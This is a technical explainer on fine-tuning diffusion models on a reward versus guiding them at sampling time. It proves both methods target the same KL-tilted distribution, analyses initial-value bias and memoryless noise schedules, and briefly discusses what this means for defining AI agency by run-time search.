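# Fine-tuning a diffusion model on a reward and guiding it at run time: one target distribution, and what that implies about agency

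## Diffusion models, rewards and the question about agency

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new images, sounds, molecules or plans of action. It starts from random noise and changes it in many small steps into something that resembles its training examples. Most current image and video generators use diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models.

Users often want a diffusion model's samples to do more than resemble its training data. A biologist wants a protein that binds tightly to its target, and an engineer wants a robot's plan to reach the goal. A reward is a function that scores how good each finished sample is, and developers can push a model toward high reward in two ways. Guidance changes the sampling steps at run time without changing the network's weights (the numbers that training sets). Fine-tuning trains the network further, until ordinary sampling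 yields high-reward outputs. Under certain conditions, both methods aim at exactly the same distribution of outputs. That result bears on the AI safety question of whether a system becomes less of an agent when its designers remove its run-time search.

### From noise to a finished sample

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and it can store a molecule or a plan as a list too. There is no single best picture of a dog, so generating one means drawing a sample from a probability distribution in which dog-like pictures are likely. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, builds the whole subject on this idea of generation as sampling.

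Let time run from t=0, where the list holds pure noise, to t=1, where it holds a finished sample. A velocity field v(x,t) gives, for every list x and time t, the direction and speed in which the numbers should change. The sampler draws random noise and then repeats one small update with step size δ:

x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ · v(x_t, t)

With fifty steps, δ is 0.02. This is a flow model, and its only randomness is the starting noise. A diffusion model also adds a little noise at every step, σ(t)·√δ·ε, where ε is a new random draw and σ(t) sets the noise's strength.

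The velocity field comes from training. In the simplest version, the training program takes a real example z and some noise ε and blends them, x_t = t·z + (1−t)·ε. The network receives the blend and the time, and must predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the example. Many different pairs could have produced the same blend, so a network that minimizes its squared error ends up predicting their average. A little algebra turns that average into a readable formula:

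v(x,t) = (E[z | x_t = x] − x) / (1 − t)

Here E[z | x_t = x] is the average finished sample, given the current blend x. At each moment, the sampler moves toward this average at the speed that would reach it exactly at t=1. Early on, the average is blurry. As x moves, fewer finished samples remain plausible, so the average sharpens and the path bends toward one of them.

Much of the literature instead uses the score, s(x,t) = ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of blends at time t. The score points in the direction in which the density p_t increases fastest. For the blending rule above, the velocity is v = (x + (1−t)·s)/t, so a network that has learned either the velocity or the score also gives us the other.

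A designer who has the score can also choose the amount of sampling noise after training. Adding (σ²/2)·s to the velocity cancels the spreading effect of the noise, so in theory the samples have the same distribution at each moment for any σ. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write flow and diffusion models as one family. The individual paths do change with σ, and the quantity of interest in fine-tuning depends on them. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, warns against replacing a noisy sampler with a noiseless one without checking whether the quantity of interest depends on the paths or only on the distribution at each moment.

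### Plans as samples

A trajectory diffusion model applies the same method to behaviour. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early one, Diffuser. Each Diffuser sample is a table with one column per time step, and each column holds the state of the world and the action to take in it.

Earlier planning systems trained a model to predict how an environment responds to actions, then used a separate optimizer to plan with it. A powerful optimizer exploited the model's errors, so its plans often looked more like adversarial examples (inputs that cause a network to make mistakes) than good behaviour. To fix this known problem, Janner and colleagues moved as much of the planning as they could into the generative model, so that sampling from it and planning with it became "nearly identical".

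Diffuser plans in a loop. It reads the current state and fills the table with noise. At each denoising step, the network produces a slightly cleaner table, and a second network, trained to predict a trajectory's total reward, supplies a gradient. The sampler shifts this table along the gradient, adds noise, and overwrites the first state with the robot's current state. When the table is clean, the robot carries out the first action, and the loop starts again from the robot's new state. The denoising steps are separate from the time steps in the plan.

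All the columns change together, because the right action now can depend on where the plan has to end. Each denoising step only makes neighbouring moments fit each other, but many such steps make the whole plan coherent and can recombine pieces of the training paths in new ways. For example, after training only on straight-line paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones. It needs no reward to reach a given goal. The sampler holds the last state fixed and the model fills in the middle, much as an image model fills in a missing patch.

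The trajectory model is trained without rewards, so the same model can serve several tasks. Adding the gradients of two rewards produces plans guided by both. Researchers have continued to develop diffusion planners. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) cites BeyondMimic, a 2025 system that controls humanoid robots through guided diffusion, and *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) cites Diffuser.

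### The tilted distribution

Call the pretrained model, before any reward is applied, the base model. Write p(x) for its distribution (also called the prior) and r(x) for the reward. The tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(λ·r(x)) / Z

The inverse temperature λ sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the base model. Dividing by Z, the average of exp(λ·r(x)) under the base model, makes the probabilities sum to one. Diffuser's target has this form, with λ=1 and the total reward of the trajectory as r. Lu points out that ordinary prompting does too, because the formula is Bayes' rule when λ=1 and the reward is the log-probability of a prompt given the image.

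The factor p(x) in the formula keeps the output near what the base model would plausibly produce. This is needed because most reward functions in this field are neural networks that give some inputs the wrong score, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the reward alone leads to undesirable artifacts.

The usual measure of that nearness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

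KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

KL(q‖p) is zero when q and p agree everywhere, and infinite when q produces something that p never does. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The tilted distribution is the q that maximizes λ times the average reward under q, minus KL(q‖p).

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a base model can produce only three plans, and λ=1.

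| Plan | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Base × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.295 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.218 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 148.41 | 1.484 | 0.487 |

The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 3.049, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. Plan C rises from 1% of runs to almost 50%. Plan A has zero reward but still comes up about 30% of the time, because the base model gives it such a high probability. Raising λ to 2 would give plan C about 97%, and setting λ to 0 would restore the base model's distribution.

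After subtracting the KL penalty, the tilted distribution scores higher than either always choosing plan C or leaving the base model unchanged. Always choosing plan C earns a reward of 5, but its divergence from the base model is 4.61, so its net value is 0.39. The unchanged base model earns 0.23 on average with no divergence, so its net value is 0.23. The tilted distribution earns 2.87 on average with a divergence of 1.76, for a net value of 1.11.

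### Computing the tilt and storing it

In this example, a guided system stores the base probabilities and the reward function. On every run it scores the three plans, multiplies each plan's base probability by a weight based on its reward, divides by Z and draws a plan. A fine-tuned system stores the resulting probabilities, 0.295, 0.218 and 0.487, and draws a plan from them. Over a thousand runs, each system would produce plan A about 295 times, plan B about 218 times and plan C about 487 times, so someone who saw only the choices could not tell the systems apart.

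A real model has too many possible outputs to list like this, so guidance has to approximate. The simplest method that Lu describes is to draw many samples from the base model, weight each by the exponential of its reward, and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. With unlimited samples, this gives the tilted distribution exactly. With a hundred samples in the three-plan example, plan C has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case it can't be picked whatever its weight would have been.

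Practical methods therefore intervene while the sample is still partly noise, using an estimate of the reward the finished sample will receive. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such estimates as look-ahead functions and organizes guidance methods by how they approximate them. One example is Diffuser's reward-predicting network, whose gradient steers the sample. Other methods denoise several samples in parallel, discarding those with low estimated rewards and copying the rest. These methods work even when the reward has no gradient, which is common in molecular design, where the reward may come from a physics simulation.

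Guidance takes extra computation on every sample. Amortization means doing that computation once, in training, instead of repeating it. If guidance adds computation g to each sample and fine-tuning takes G in total, fine-tuning takes less computation overall once the model has produced more than G/g samples. Uehara and colleagues discuss one direct way to amortize, distillation, which trains the network to reproduce a guided sampler's results without guidance. They also recommend using guidance on top of a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning may not capture everything in the reward. A real system can therefore store any share of the tilt in its weights and compute the rest at run time.

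### Tools, agents and the missing search

AI safety researchers often distinguish tools, which return an answer and leave people to act on it, from agents, which act in pursuit of a goal. Some safety arguments base this distinction on what the system computes at run time. A system counts as an agent if it plans or searches, meaning that it generates candidate courses of action, scores them against an objective and favours those that score well. A system that only applies a fixed mapping from input to output counts as a tool. The worry behind this criterion is reasonable, because a search can find a plan that nobody foresaw and applies the objective to every new situation.

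The criterion is hard to apply even to familiar software. A phone's route planner looks like a tool because it only reports routes, but it finds them by searching for the quickest. Chess programs raise the opposite difficulty. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) contrast a program that explores a tree of possible moves with a neural network that proposes a move instantly, and they describe the network as also planning, but implicitly. They think the degree of agency helps separate "the dangerous competitor and the useful tool", but they measure it by the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

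Diffuser with its reward gradient meets the run-time criterion fairly clearly, since it repeatedly evaluates and improves a draft plan before the robot moves. If an engineer instead fine-tunes the same trajectory model on the same reward, planning no longer uses the reward-predicting network, only denoising. A strict reader might call denoising a search as well, but then the base model was already searching before anyone gave it a reward. If the fine-tuning reaches the tilted distribution, the robot draws the same plans with the same frequencies as it did with the reward gradient.

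Fine-tuning and run-time guidance have the same target distribution, so it seems a designer can remove the search while keeping the behaviour. Either a system can pass the run-time test without becoming any safer, or moving a computation into the weights changes something that matters.

There are three main answers. The first is that nothing changes, because agency lies in what a system does, and these two systems do the same things. The second is that the objective has moved into the training process, so anyone looking for the optimization should look there. The third is that the fine-tuned system has become a different kind of optimizer, one that applies a learned mapping, whereas the guided system works out each case afresh.

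## Why fine-tuning and guidance share an optimum

All three answers share the premise that fine-tuning and guidance have the same target distribution. The proof takes a few lines for finished samples, and the same argument then applies to the whole path a sample takes from noise.

### The best distribution over finished samples

Suppose a developer could choose any distribution q over finished samples. The developer wants a high average reward, E_q[r], and a small divergence from the base model p, so the objective is

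J(q) = E_q[r] − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

The logarithm of the tilted distribution p* is log p(x) + λ·r(x) − log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL(q‖p*) gives

KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖p) − λ·E_q[r] + log Z

and rearranging gives

λ·J(q) = log Z − KL(q‖p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p*. The tilted distribution p* is therefore the only distribution that maximizes the objective. Lu proves the result this way, while Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, derives it from a duality formula in the theory of rare events.

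The last equation also shows how far any other distribution falls below the maximum of J. In the three-plan example, always choosing plan C falls short by 0.72, which is the divergence of that choice from the tilted distribution. Because only one distribution maximizes J, two training algorithms that both fully maximize it produce models that give the same outputs with the same frequencies, even if the models' weights are very different.

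The KL term matters even when λ is very large. As λ grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward sample that the base model can produce. Without the KL term, the optimum is the highest-reward sample of any kind, even if the base model would never produce it and a learned reward may score it wrongly. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, tested this on eight-letter DNA sequences whose true binding activity they knew. A model fine-tuned without the KL term scored 1.0 on the learned reward but 0.76 on the true one, and it produced the same sequence every time. With the KL term, the scores were 0.99 and 0.88.

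### From samples to sampling paths

We can't set q directly, but if the reward has an upper limit, we can sample from q exactly by drawing from the base model and accepting each sample with a probability proportional to exp(λ·r). According to Tang, the average number of draws per accepted sample is the largest value of exp(λ·r) divided by Z, which is 148.41/3.049, or about 49, in the three-plan example. Changing the sampling steps can produce the same distribution in one pass.

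As the step size δ shrinks, the base sampler approaches a stochastic differential equation:

dx_t = b(x_t,t) dt + σ(t) dB_t

Here b, the drift, is the velocity plus the (σ²/2)·s term that compensates for the sampling noise, and dB_t is what the random term √δ·ε becomes for tiny steps. A controlled sampler adds a push u:

dx_t = [b(x_t,t) + σ(t)·u(x_t,t)] dt + σ(t) dB_t

The control problem is to find the u that minimizes the average of

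½ ∫₀¹ |u(x_t,t)|² dt − λ·r(x_1)

The first term is a penalty for pushing, and the second is the reward with its sign reversed. Let P be the base sampler's distribution over whole paths and Q the controlled sampler's, with both starting from the same noise distribution. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random processes, shows that the average penalty is exactly the KL divergence KL(Q‖P).

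A single step shows why. From a point x, the base sampler's next point follows a normal distribution with mean x + δ·b and variance σ²·δ. The push shifts the mean by δ·σ·u and leaves the variance alone. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

(δ·σ·|u|)² / (2·σ²·δ) = ½·|u|²·δ

The divergence for a whole path is the sum of the average divergences at its steps, and as the steps shrink, this sum approaches the integral. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) does the same calculation for a sampler with a finite number of steps. With fifty steps, a push of size 1 adds 0.01 to the divergence at each step, for a total of 0.5.

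The calculation also shows why the controlled sampler has to keep the base sampler's noise variance. If the two variances differed, each step would add an amount that does not shrink with δ, and the total would grow without limit as the steps got smaller.

The control problem is therefore the earlier objective with paths in place of samples, and the same proof applies. The best distribution over paths is

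Q*(path) = P(path) · exp(λ·r(x_1)) / Z

The weight depends only on where the path ends, so adding up the weighted probabilities of all paths that end at x gives p(x)·exp(λ·r(x))/Z, which is the tilted distribution again.

Uehara and colleagues also prove a property they call bridge preservation. Among the paths that end at a given sample, Q* keeps the base model's proportions. The optimal sampler changes how often each image appears, but not the relative frequencies of the paths that lead to it. It also incurs no more penalty for pushing than the change in the finished samples requires. If a diffusion sampler generated the three plans, the average penalty would be 1.76, the same as the divergence between the tilted and base distributions.

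Q* can have a different distribution of starting noise from the fixed one an ordinary sampler draws from. Pushing the sample during denoising doesn't change the starting noise, so it is certain to achieve Q* only if the finished sample is independent of that noise.

### The function that both methods need

The h-function gives the optimal push. It is the base model's average of the exponentiated reward, given the current point:

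h(x,t) = E[ exp(λ·r(x_1)) | x_t = x ]

At t=1 no randomness remains, so h is exp(λ·r(x)). Earlier, h is large at points from which the base model would often produce high-reward samples.

The value function V(x,t) is the lowest expected future cost from x at time t, where the expected cost is the KL divergence minus λ times the average reward. Applying the same proof to the paths that continue from x shows that V(x,t) = −log h(x,t).

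The push follows from looking at one small step. Under Q*, the probability of moving from x to a nearby point y is the base probability multiplied by h(y,t+δ)/h(x,t). Over such a short distance log h is almost a straight line, and multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line moves its mean without changing its width. The mean moves by the variance times the slope, σ²·δ·∇log h. A push u moves the mean by δ·σ·u. Setting the two equal gives

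u*(x,t) = σ(t)·∇log h(x,t) = −σ(t)·∇V(x,t)

Mathematicians call this reweighting Doob's h-transform, after J. L. Doob, who studied random motion conditioned on where it ends up.

Guidance arrives at the same function from another direction. A guided sampler needs the score for noisy versions of the tilted samples. Lu shows that adding noise to the tilted samples gives the density p_t(x)·h(x,t)/Z at time t. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z and leaves

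s*(x,t) = s(x,t) + ∇log h(x,t)

Exact guidance therefore adds ∇log h to the base model's score at every step, while fine-tuning trains a network whose output already includes it.

For example, suppose the base model produces only −1 and +1, equally often, and exp(λ·r) is 1 for −1 and 3 for +1. The tilted distribution then gives +1 a probability of 3/4. Halfway through sampling, at t=0.5, the base model behaves as follows from three points.

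| Current point x | Chance that the base model finishes at +1 | h(x,t) | ∇log h(x,t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 98% | 2.96 | 0.05 |

The correction is large at x=0, where the outcome is still undecided. It is small at x=+1, where the sample is already heading for the high reward, and at x=−1, where reaching the high reward would require a path that the base model hardly ever takes.

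The exact h-function usually can't be computed, because it averages over every way the sampler might continue. One approximation adds the gradient of the reward itself, λ·∇r(x), at each step, but Uehara and colleagues point out that this has no justification before t=1, because the reward scores finished samples and x is still partly noise. A better approximation uses the gradient of the average reward, λ·E[r(x_1) | x_t = x], which Lu shows is accurate when λ is small. In the two-output example, it gives 1.10 at x=0, close to the correct 1.00, but 0.08 at x=−1, where the correct value is 0.14. A third option, the plug-in estimate, simulates a few finished samples and averages exp(λ·r) over them. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) notes that practitioners often use very few samples, which biases the result.

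Classifier-free guidance, the most familiar kind in image generation, often has a different target. It runs the network with and without the prompt and adds w times the difference to the score without the prompt. When w=1 and the scores are exact, this is the ordinary tilt toward images that fit the prompt. Users often choose a larger w to make images follow the prompt more closely. Lu shows that the sampler then uses the w-th power of an average, whereas the correct tilt needs the average of a w-th power. The two agree only at w=1, so the equivalence result does not apply to every technique called guidance.

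### Why a deterministic sampler needs half the correction

In the stochastic sampler, the push adds σ·u* = σ²·∇log h to the drift. A deterministic sampler with the same target needs only half as much, because its drift gives the score half the weight.

Take the noise setting σ² = 2(1−t)/t, which, with the blending rule used so far, makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. The velocity is then

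v = x/t + (σ²/2)·s

The deterministic sampler uses only this velocity, so adding ∇log h to the score s changes its motion by (σ²/2)·∇log h. The stochastic sampler adds another (σ²/2)·s to the velocity, so its drift changes by σ²·∇log h.

The two-output example confirms this. At t=0.5, σ² is 2. At x=0, the base model is equally likely to finish at −1 or +1, so the average finished sample is 0 and the velocity is 0. Under the tilted distribution, +1 is three times as likely as −1 from the same point, so the average finished sample is 0.5. The velocity formula then gives (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, which is half of σ²·∇log h = 2.

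Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use the same factor in their fine-tuning method, where the tuned velocity differs from the base velocity by σ·u/2. A developer can then fine-tune with sampling noise and generate without it. For guidance, *Are we really tilting?* similarly shows that a deterministic sampler with the exact h-function draws from the tilted distribution, provided that the starting noise and the finished sample are independent.

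### From control theory to diffusion models

Control theorists had most of this mathematics before anyone fine-tuned a diffusion model. In a problem of this kind, the value function satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which relates the cost at one moment to the cost just afterwards:

∂V/∂t + b·∇V + (σ²/2)·ΔV − (σ²/2)·|∇V|² = 0

The symbol Δ stands for the sum of the second derivatives. The squared term makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve. Substituting V = −log h cancels it:

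∂h/∂t + b·∇h + (σ²/2)·Δh = 0

This equation is linear, and the Feynman–Kac formula gives its solution as an average over random paths of the uncontrolled system, which is the definition of h. One can therefore find the optimal control from those paths.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues credit this formula for V to a 2005 paper by Hilbert Kappen, and cite 2006 work by Emanuel Todorov for the related problem in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Todorov's controller chooses the probabilities of the next state, and its penalty is their KL divergence from the probabilities the system would have without control. With that penalty, the equation for exp(−V) also becomes linear. This linearity requires a particular match between the penalty on control and the noise, which many physical systems lack. A diffusion sampler has this match by design, because the push and the noise act on the same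 numbers.

Uehara and colleagues applied the approach to diffusion fine-tuning in 2024, letting the optimizer choose the distribution of starting noise as well as the push. They proved that the optimal sampler then has density p_t(x)·h(x,t)/Z at every time t, so its finished samples follow the tilted distribution exactly. The best starting distribution is the ordinary noise reweighted by h(x,0). Their training method generates this reweighted noise with a second diffusion process, which adds a model to train and another source of error.

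Tang then supplied the rigorous conditions. The KL formula for the control cost can fail if the push is too large too often, so Tang restricts the argument to controls for which Girsanov's theorem holds. Tang also proves that the push derived from a solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is optimal if the solution is smooth and does not grow too fast, and the push meets this restriction. Tang assumes that such a solution exists.

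Tang also asked whether the result survives a different penalty. An f-divergence averages f(q(x)/p(x)) under the base model, where f is a convex function, and KL(q‖p) is the case f(t) = t·log t. Under suitable conditions, the best q for another f is

q(x) = p(x) · (f′)⁻¹( λ·(r(x) − c) )

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL(q‖p), (f′)⁻¹ is an exponential, so c comes out of the formula as a simple scaling factor. For most other choices it stays inside and is hard to compute. A general f-divergence between paths also does not split into a sum over steps, so the short calculation behind the control cost no longer works.

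Tang works around this by dropping c, rescaling the weights, and treating their logarithm as a new reward in the original KL problem. The penalty on paths is then still KL, and only the reward has changed. For the reversed divergence KL(p‖q), for example, the true optimum gives more weight to samples with higher rewards, but Tang's version weights each sample in proportion to 1/r(x), which makes high-reward samples rarer. The extension therefore does not show that fine-tuning and guidance share an optimum under every penalty a designer might prefer.

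None of these proofs shows that training will find the optimum. Han and colleagues address this question for samplers with a finite number of steps. They treat the fine-tuned score as the control and update it repeatedly at each step, working backwards from the last. If the KL penalty is large enough, there is a single optimal control, and each round of updates shrinks the error by at least a fixed fraction.

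The guarantee holds even if the reward has several peaks, but it assumes a smooth, known reward and an exact update at every possible x, which a neural network can only approximate. A heavy penalty also means a small λ, so the theorem covers weak tilts better than strong ones. Because the sampler starts from ordinary noise, it converges to the tilted distribution only if the independence condition also holds.

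### When the equality is exact

A guided system and a fine-tuned one produce exactly the same distribution under the following conditions.

- Both use the same base model, reward and λ. Tilts add up, so guiding an already fine-tuned model with the same reward and λ doubles the tilt.
- Z is finite. This holds for any reward with an upper limit. It fails, for example, if the base model is a normal distribution with variance 1, the reward is x² and λ is at least ½. The weights then grow at least as fast as the base probabilities fall, and no tilted distribution exists.
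- Neither system produces anything that the base model cannot. Exact guidance meets this condition automatically, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight leaves zero. Fine-tuning meets it only if the training really enforces the KL penalty.
- The finished sample is independent of the starting noise. Then h(x,0) equals Z for every x, and the best starting distribution is the ordinary one. Standard deterministic sampling breaks this condition.
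- The guided system has the exact h-function, and the fine-tuned model has fully converged.

The list assumes that both methods use KL divergence to penalize their pushes. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, show that a different penalty can lead to a different optimum. They guide a sampler that has no noise and penalize the squared size of the push, which in that setting is no longer a KL divergence. In their example, the base model is a normal distribution and the reward falls with the squared distance from a chosen point. With a base variance of 1 and λ=1, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33, while the optimum of their problem, for the same base model, reward and λ, has a variance of 0.06.

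Small violations of the last condition have a limited effect. Tang bounds the difference between the tilted distribution and the output of a sampler whose drift is slightly wrong. If the noise strength is 1 throughout, the starting distribution is correct and the typical error in the drift is 0.1, then no event's probability is off by more than 5 percentage points. The bound divides the drift error by the noise strength, so the guarantee is weaker for samplers that add little noise.

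## When the starting noise spoils the equivalence

In everyday use, most image generators fail the condition that the finished sample be independent of the starting noise. They add no noise along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error initial value function bias, or initial-value bias for short.

The tilted distribution gives more weight to high-reward samples, and therefore to the starting noises that tend to lead to them. A push can't change how likely each starting noise is, because it only changes where a sample goes after the sampler has drawn that noise.

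Suppose the base model produces −1 and +1 equally often, and exp(λ·r) is 1 for −1 and 3 for +1. Suppose also that 20% of runs with a negative starting value end at +1, compared with 80% of runs with a positive one.

| Starting value | Base chance of +1 | h at the start | Chance of +1 with the best push | Share of ordinary starts | Share of starts under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 20% | 1.4 | 43% | 50% | 35% |
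| Positive | 80% | 2.6 | 92% | 50% | 65% |

With ordinary starts and the best push, the sampler produces +1 in 68% of runs. Under the tilted distribution, +1 has a probability of 75%, which the same push reaches if the starts are drawn in the proportions shown in the last column.

Drawing many complete samples and picking one by its weight avoids the problem, because picking a sample also picks its starting noise. Language models avoid it too, since they have no starting noise. Developers routinely fine-tune them on a reward with a KL penalty, and the optimum is the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues think initial-value bias is the likely reason the same penalty is rarely used with diffusion models.

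### The optimum of the naive problem

Call the control problem with ordinary starting noise the naive problem. The base and controlled samplers share the same starting distribution, so the KL divergence between their paths is an average over starting values. The problem therefore splits into a separate one for each start x₀, and the best distribution of finished samples from that start is

p*(x₁ | x₀) = p(x₁ | x₀) · exp(λ·r(x₁)) / h(x₀,0)

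The divisor is h(x₀,0) and not Z, because the probabilities have to sum to one for each start separately. Multiplying by p(x₀) and using V = −log h gives the joint distribution:

p*(x₀,x₁) = p(x₀,x₁) · exp(λ·r(x₁) + V(x₀,0))

V(x₀,0) is lowest for the most promising starts, so the extra term removes exactly the additional weight that the tilt would give them. Averaging over the starts leaves

p*(x₁) = p(x₁) · exp(λ·r(x₁)) · E[ 1/h(x₀,0) | x₁ ]

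This is the tilted distribution only if the last factor is the same for every x₁. That holds when the start and the finished sample are independent, because h(x₀,0) then equals Z for every start and the factor is 1/Z.

Conversely, if the factor is constant, it must be 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one, so the average of 1/h over all starts is 1/Z. But the average of h is Z, and the average of 1/h is larger than one divided by the average of h unless h is constant. The naive optimum is therefore the tilted distribution only if every start has the same h. This can happen by chance for a particular reward, such as one that scores a feature the starting noise doesn't affect, but it happens for every reward only if the finished sample and the starting noise are independent.

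Without sampling noise, the starting noise x₀ determines the finished sample x₁. V(x₀,0) is then −λ·r(x₁), so the two terms in the exponent cancel and the optimum is the base model itself. The sampling equation gives the same result, since its push term, σ·u, is zero when σ is zero. With a little noise, changing the drift by w takes a push of w/σ and adds to the penalty at a rate of w²/(2σ²). Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same change, so the optimal push shrinks to zero as the noise does.

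### A Gaussian example

Suppose the starting noise and the finished sample x₁ are both standard normal, with correlation ρ. The reward is c·x₁ and λ=1, so the tilted distribution of x₁ has mean c and variance 1.

From a given start x₀, the base model's finished sample has mean ρ·x₀ and variance 1−ρ². The tilt moves this mean by c times the variance, or c(1−ρ²). The starts average zero, so the naive optimum has mean c(1−ρ²), which is 0.36c at ρ=0.8.

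The other 0.64c would have to come from the starting noise, which has mean ρ·c, or 0.8c, under the tilt. The correlation carries 0.8 of that shift through to the finished sample, so the push cannot produce most of the change that the reward requires.

The correlation depends on how much noise the sampler adds. For the standard flow with a constant noise strength σ, a covariance formula in *Are we really tilting?* gives ρ = exp(−πσ²/4).

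| Noise strength σ | Correlation ρ | Mean of the naive optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.36c |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.79c |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.998c |

A noise strength of 2 almost removes the bias here, but the strength needed depends on the base model. If its outputs had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the correlation at σ=2 would be 0.73, and the naive optimum would make less than half of the correct shift.

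### Guidance has the same bias

A guided stochastic sampler with the exact h-function applies the same push that naive fine-tuning learns, and it also starts from ordinary noise, so the bias is the same. *Are we really tilting?* derives it for a normal base model and a reward of −(x−a)², which favours samples near a point a. For a base variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, its formulas give these results:

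| Distribution | How far the mean moves toward a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, λ=1 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Guided sampler, λ=1 | 42% | 0.43 |
| Guided sampler, λ=2.8 | 67% | 0.19 |

At λ=1, the guided samples move too little and stay too spread out. In the last row, the higher λ corrects the mean but makes the variance much too small, whereas with the linear reward of the previous example it would have corrected the whole distribution. *Are we really tilting?* proves that with λ unchanged, every schedule that leaves some correlation gets both the mean and the variance wrong.

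The theorem's wording refers to the deterministic guided sampler, but its formulas describe the stochastic one. Halving the correction converts between the two only when the starting noise and the final sample are independent. In the linear example with ρ=0.8, the deterministic sampler with half the correction reaches a mean of c(1−ρ) = 0.20c, even further from the target than 0.36c.

A guided sampler and a naively fine-tuned one still match each other if they use the same sampling noise and the same push, although neither matches the tilted distribution. With different noise schedules, they no longer match. In the linear example, fine-tuning at σ=1 gives a mean of 0.79c, while stochastic guidance at σ=0.53 gives 0.36c. Comparing a guided system with a fine-tuned one therefore requires accounting for the noise schedule as well as the reward.

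### Learning where to start

One repair, used by Uehara and colleagues and in Tang's analysis, is to let the optimizer choose the starting distribution too, with a penalty for departing from ordinary noise. In the Gaussian example, the best starting distribution has mean 0.8c, which contributes 0.64c to the finished sample, and the push contributes the remaining 0.36c.

To find the best starting distribution, Uehara and colleagues run the base model from many starting noises and record the reward of each finished sample. They then train a network to predict log h(x₀,0) from the starting noise. Averaging exp(λ·r) directly is unstable when λ is large, because a few samples dominate. In their DNA experiments, λ was 100 or more. They recommend predicting the reward itself, which gives the right answer, up to a constant, if the remaining randomness in the reward is the same for every starting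 noise.

Uehara and colleagues then use their second diffusion process to generate the starting points. They chose it over a normal distribution with an adjustable mean because the best starting distribution may have several peaks. The second process always begins at one fixed point, so it has no initial-value bias of its own. They then train the push for the main process from these new starting points.

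When the sampler adds no noise, the starting distribution has to do all the work. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, use this for distilled generators, which are networks trained to reproduce a diffusion model's results in one or a few steps. A distilled generator often has no stochastic process to control, and the KL divergence between its outputs before and after fine-tuning is too hard to compute. Eyring and colleagues leave the generator g unchanged and show that it produces the tilted distribution if its starting noise has the density

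p*(x₀) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(λ·r(g(x₀)))

A small add-on network f, the noise hypernetwork, learns to shift ordinary noise x₀ toward this density. The generator then turns x₀ + f(x₀) into an image. Other methods search for a good starting noise separately for every image, which can take more than ten minutes. The hypernetwork moves that work into training, and Eyring and colleagues report that it recovers a substantial portion of the quality gain with a fraction of the computation.

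Training maximizes the reward minus ½|f(x₀)|², which is only part of the KL divergence between the shifted and ordinary noise. The remaining term measures how much the shift squeezes or stretches the noise. Eyring and colleagues drop this term because it is small when f changes slowly with the starting noise. They prove that its size is at most d·(−log(1−L) − L), where d is the number of noise values and L, which must be below 1, limits how quickly f changes. For d = 16,384, this bound is 0.8 when L = 0.01 but 88 when L = 0.1.

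Dropping the term can have a large effect when the tilt has to reshape the noise as well as shift it. Suppose the generator outputs its starting noise unchanged, with variance 1. For the reward c·x, the best shift is the same for every start, so the simplified penalty gives exactly the right distribution. For the reward −(x−a)² with λ=1, the tilted distribution has variance 0.33, but the optimum under the simplified penalty has variance 0.11. Each start moves to its own best compromise between reward and distance, which pulls the samples too close together.

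### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave the starting distribution alone and choose a sampling noise that erases its influence. They call a process memoryless if its start and finish are independent. For a training blend α(t)·z + β(t)·ε of an example z and noise ε, they define

η = β·(β·α′/α − β′)

where a prime means the rate of change over time. The memoryless schedule is σ² = 2η. In the standard flow, α=t and β=1−t, so η = (1−t)/t, and the schedule is the σ² = 2(1−t)/t that made a deterministic sampler need half the correction. This noise strength is infinite at t=0 and falls to zero at t=1. For diffusion models, the schedule reproduces a well-known sampler from 2020, DDPM (short for denoising diffusion probabilistic models). For flow models it was new.

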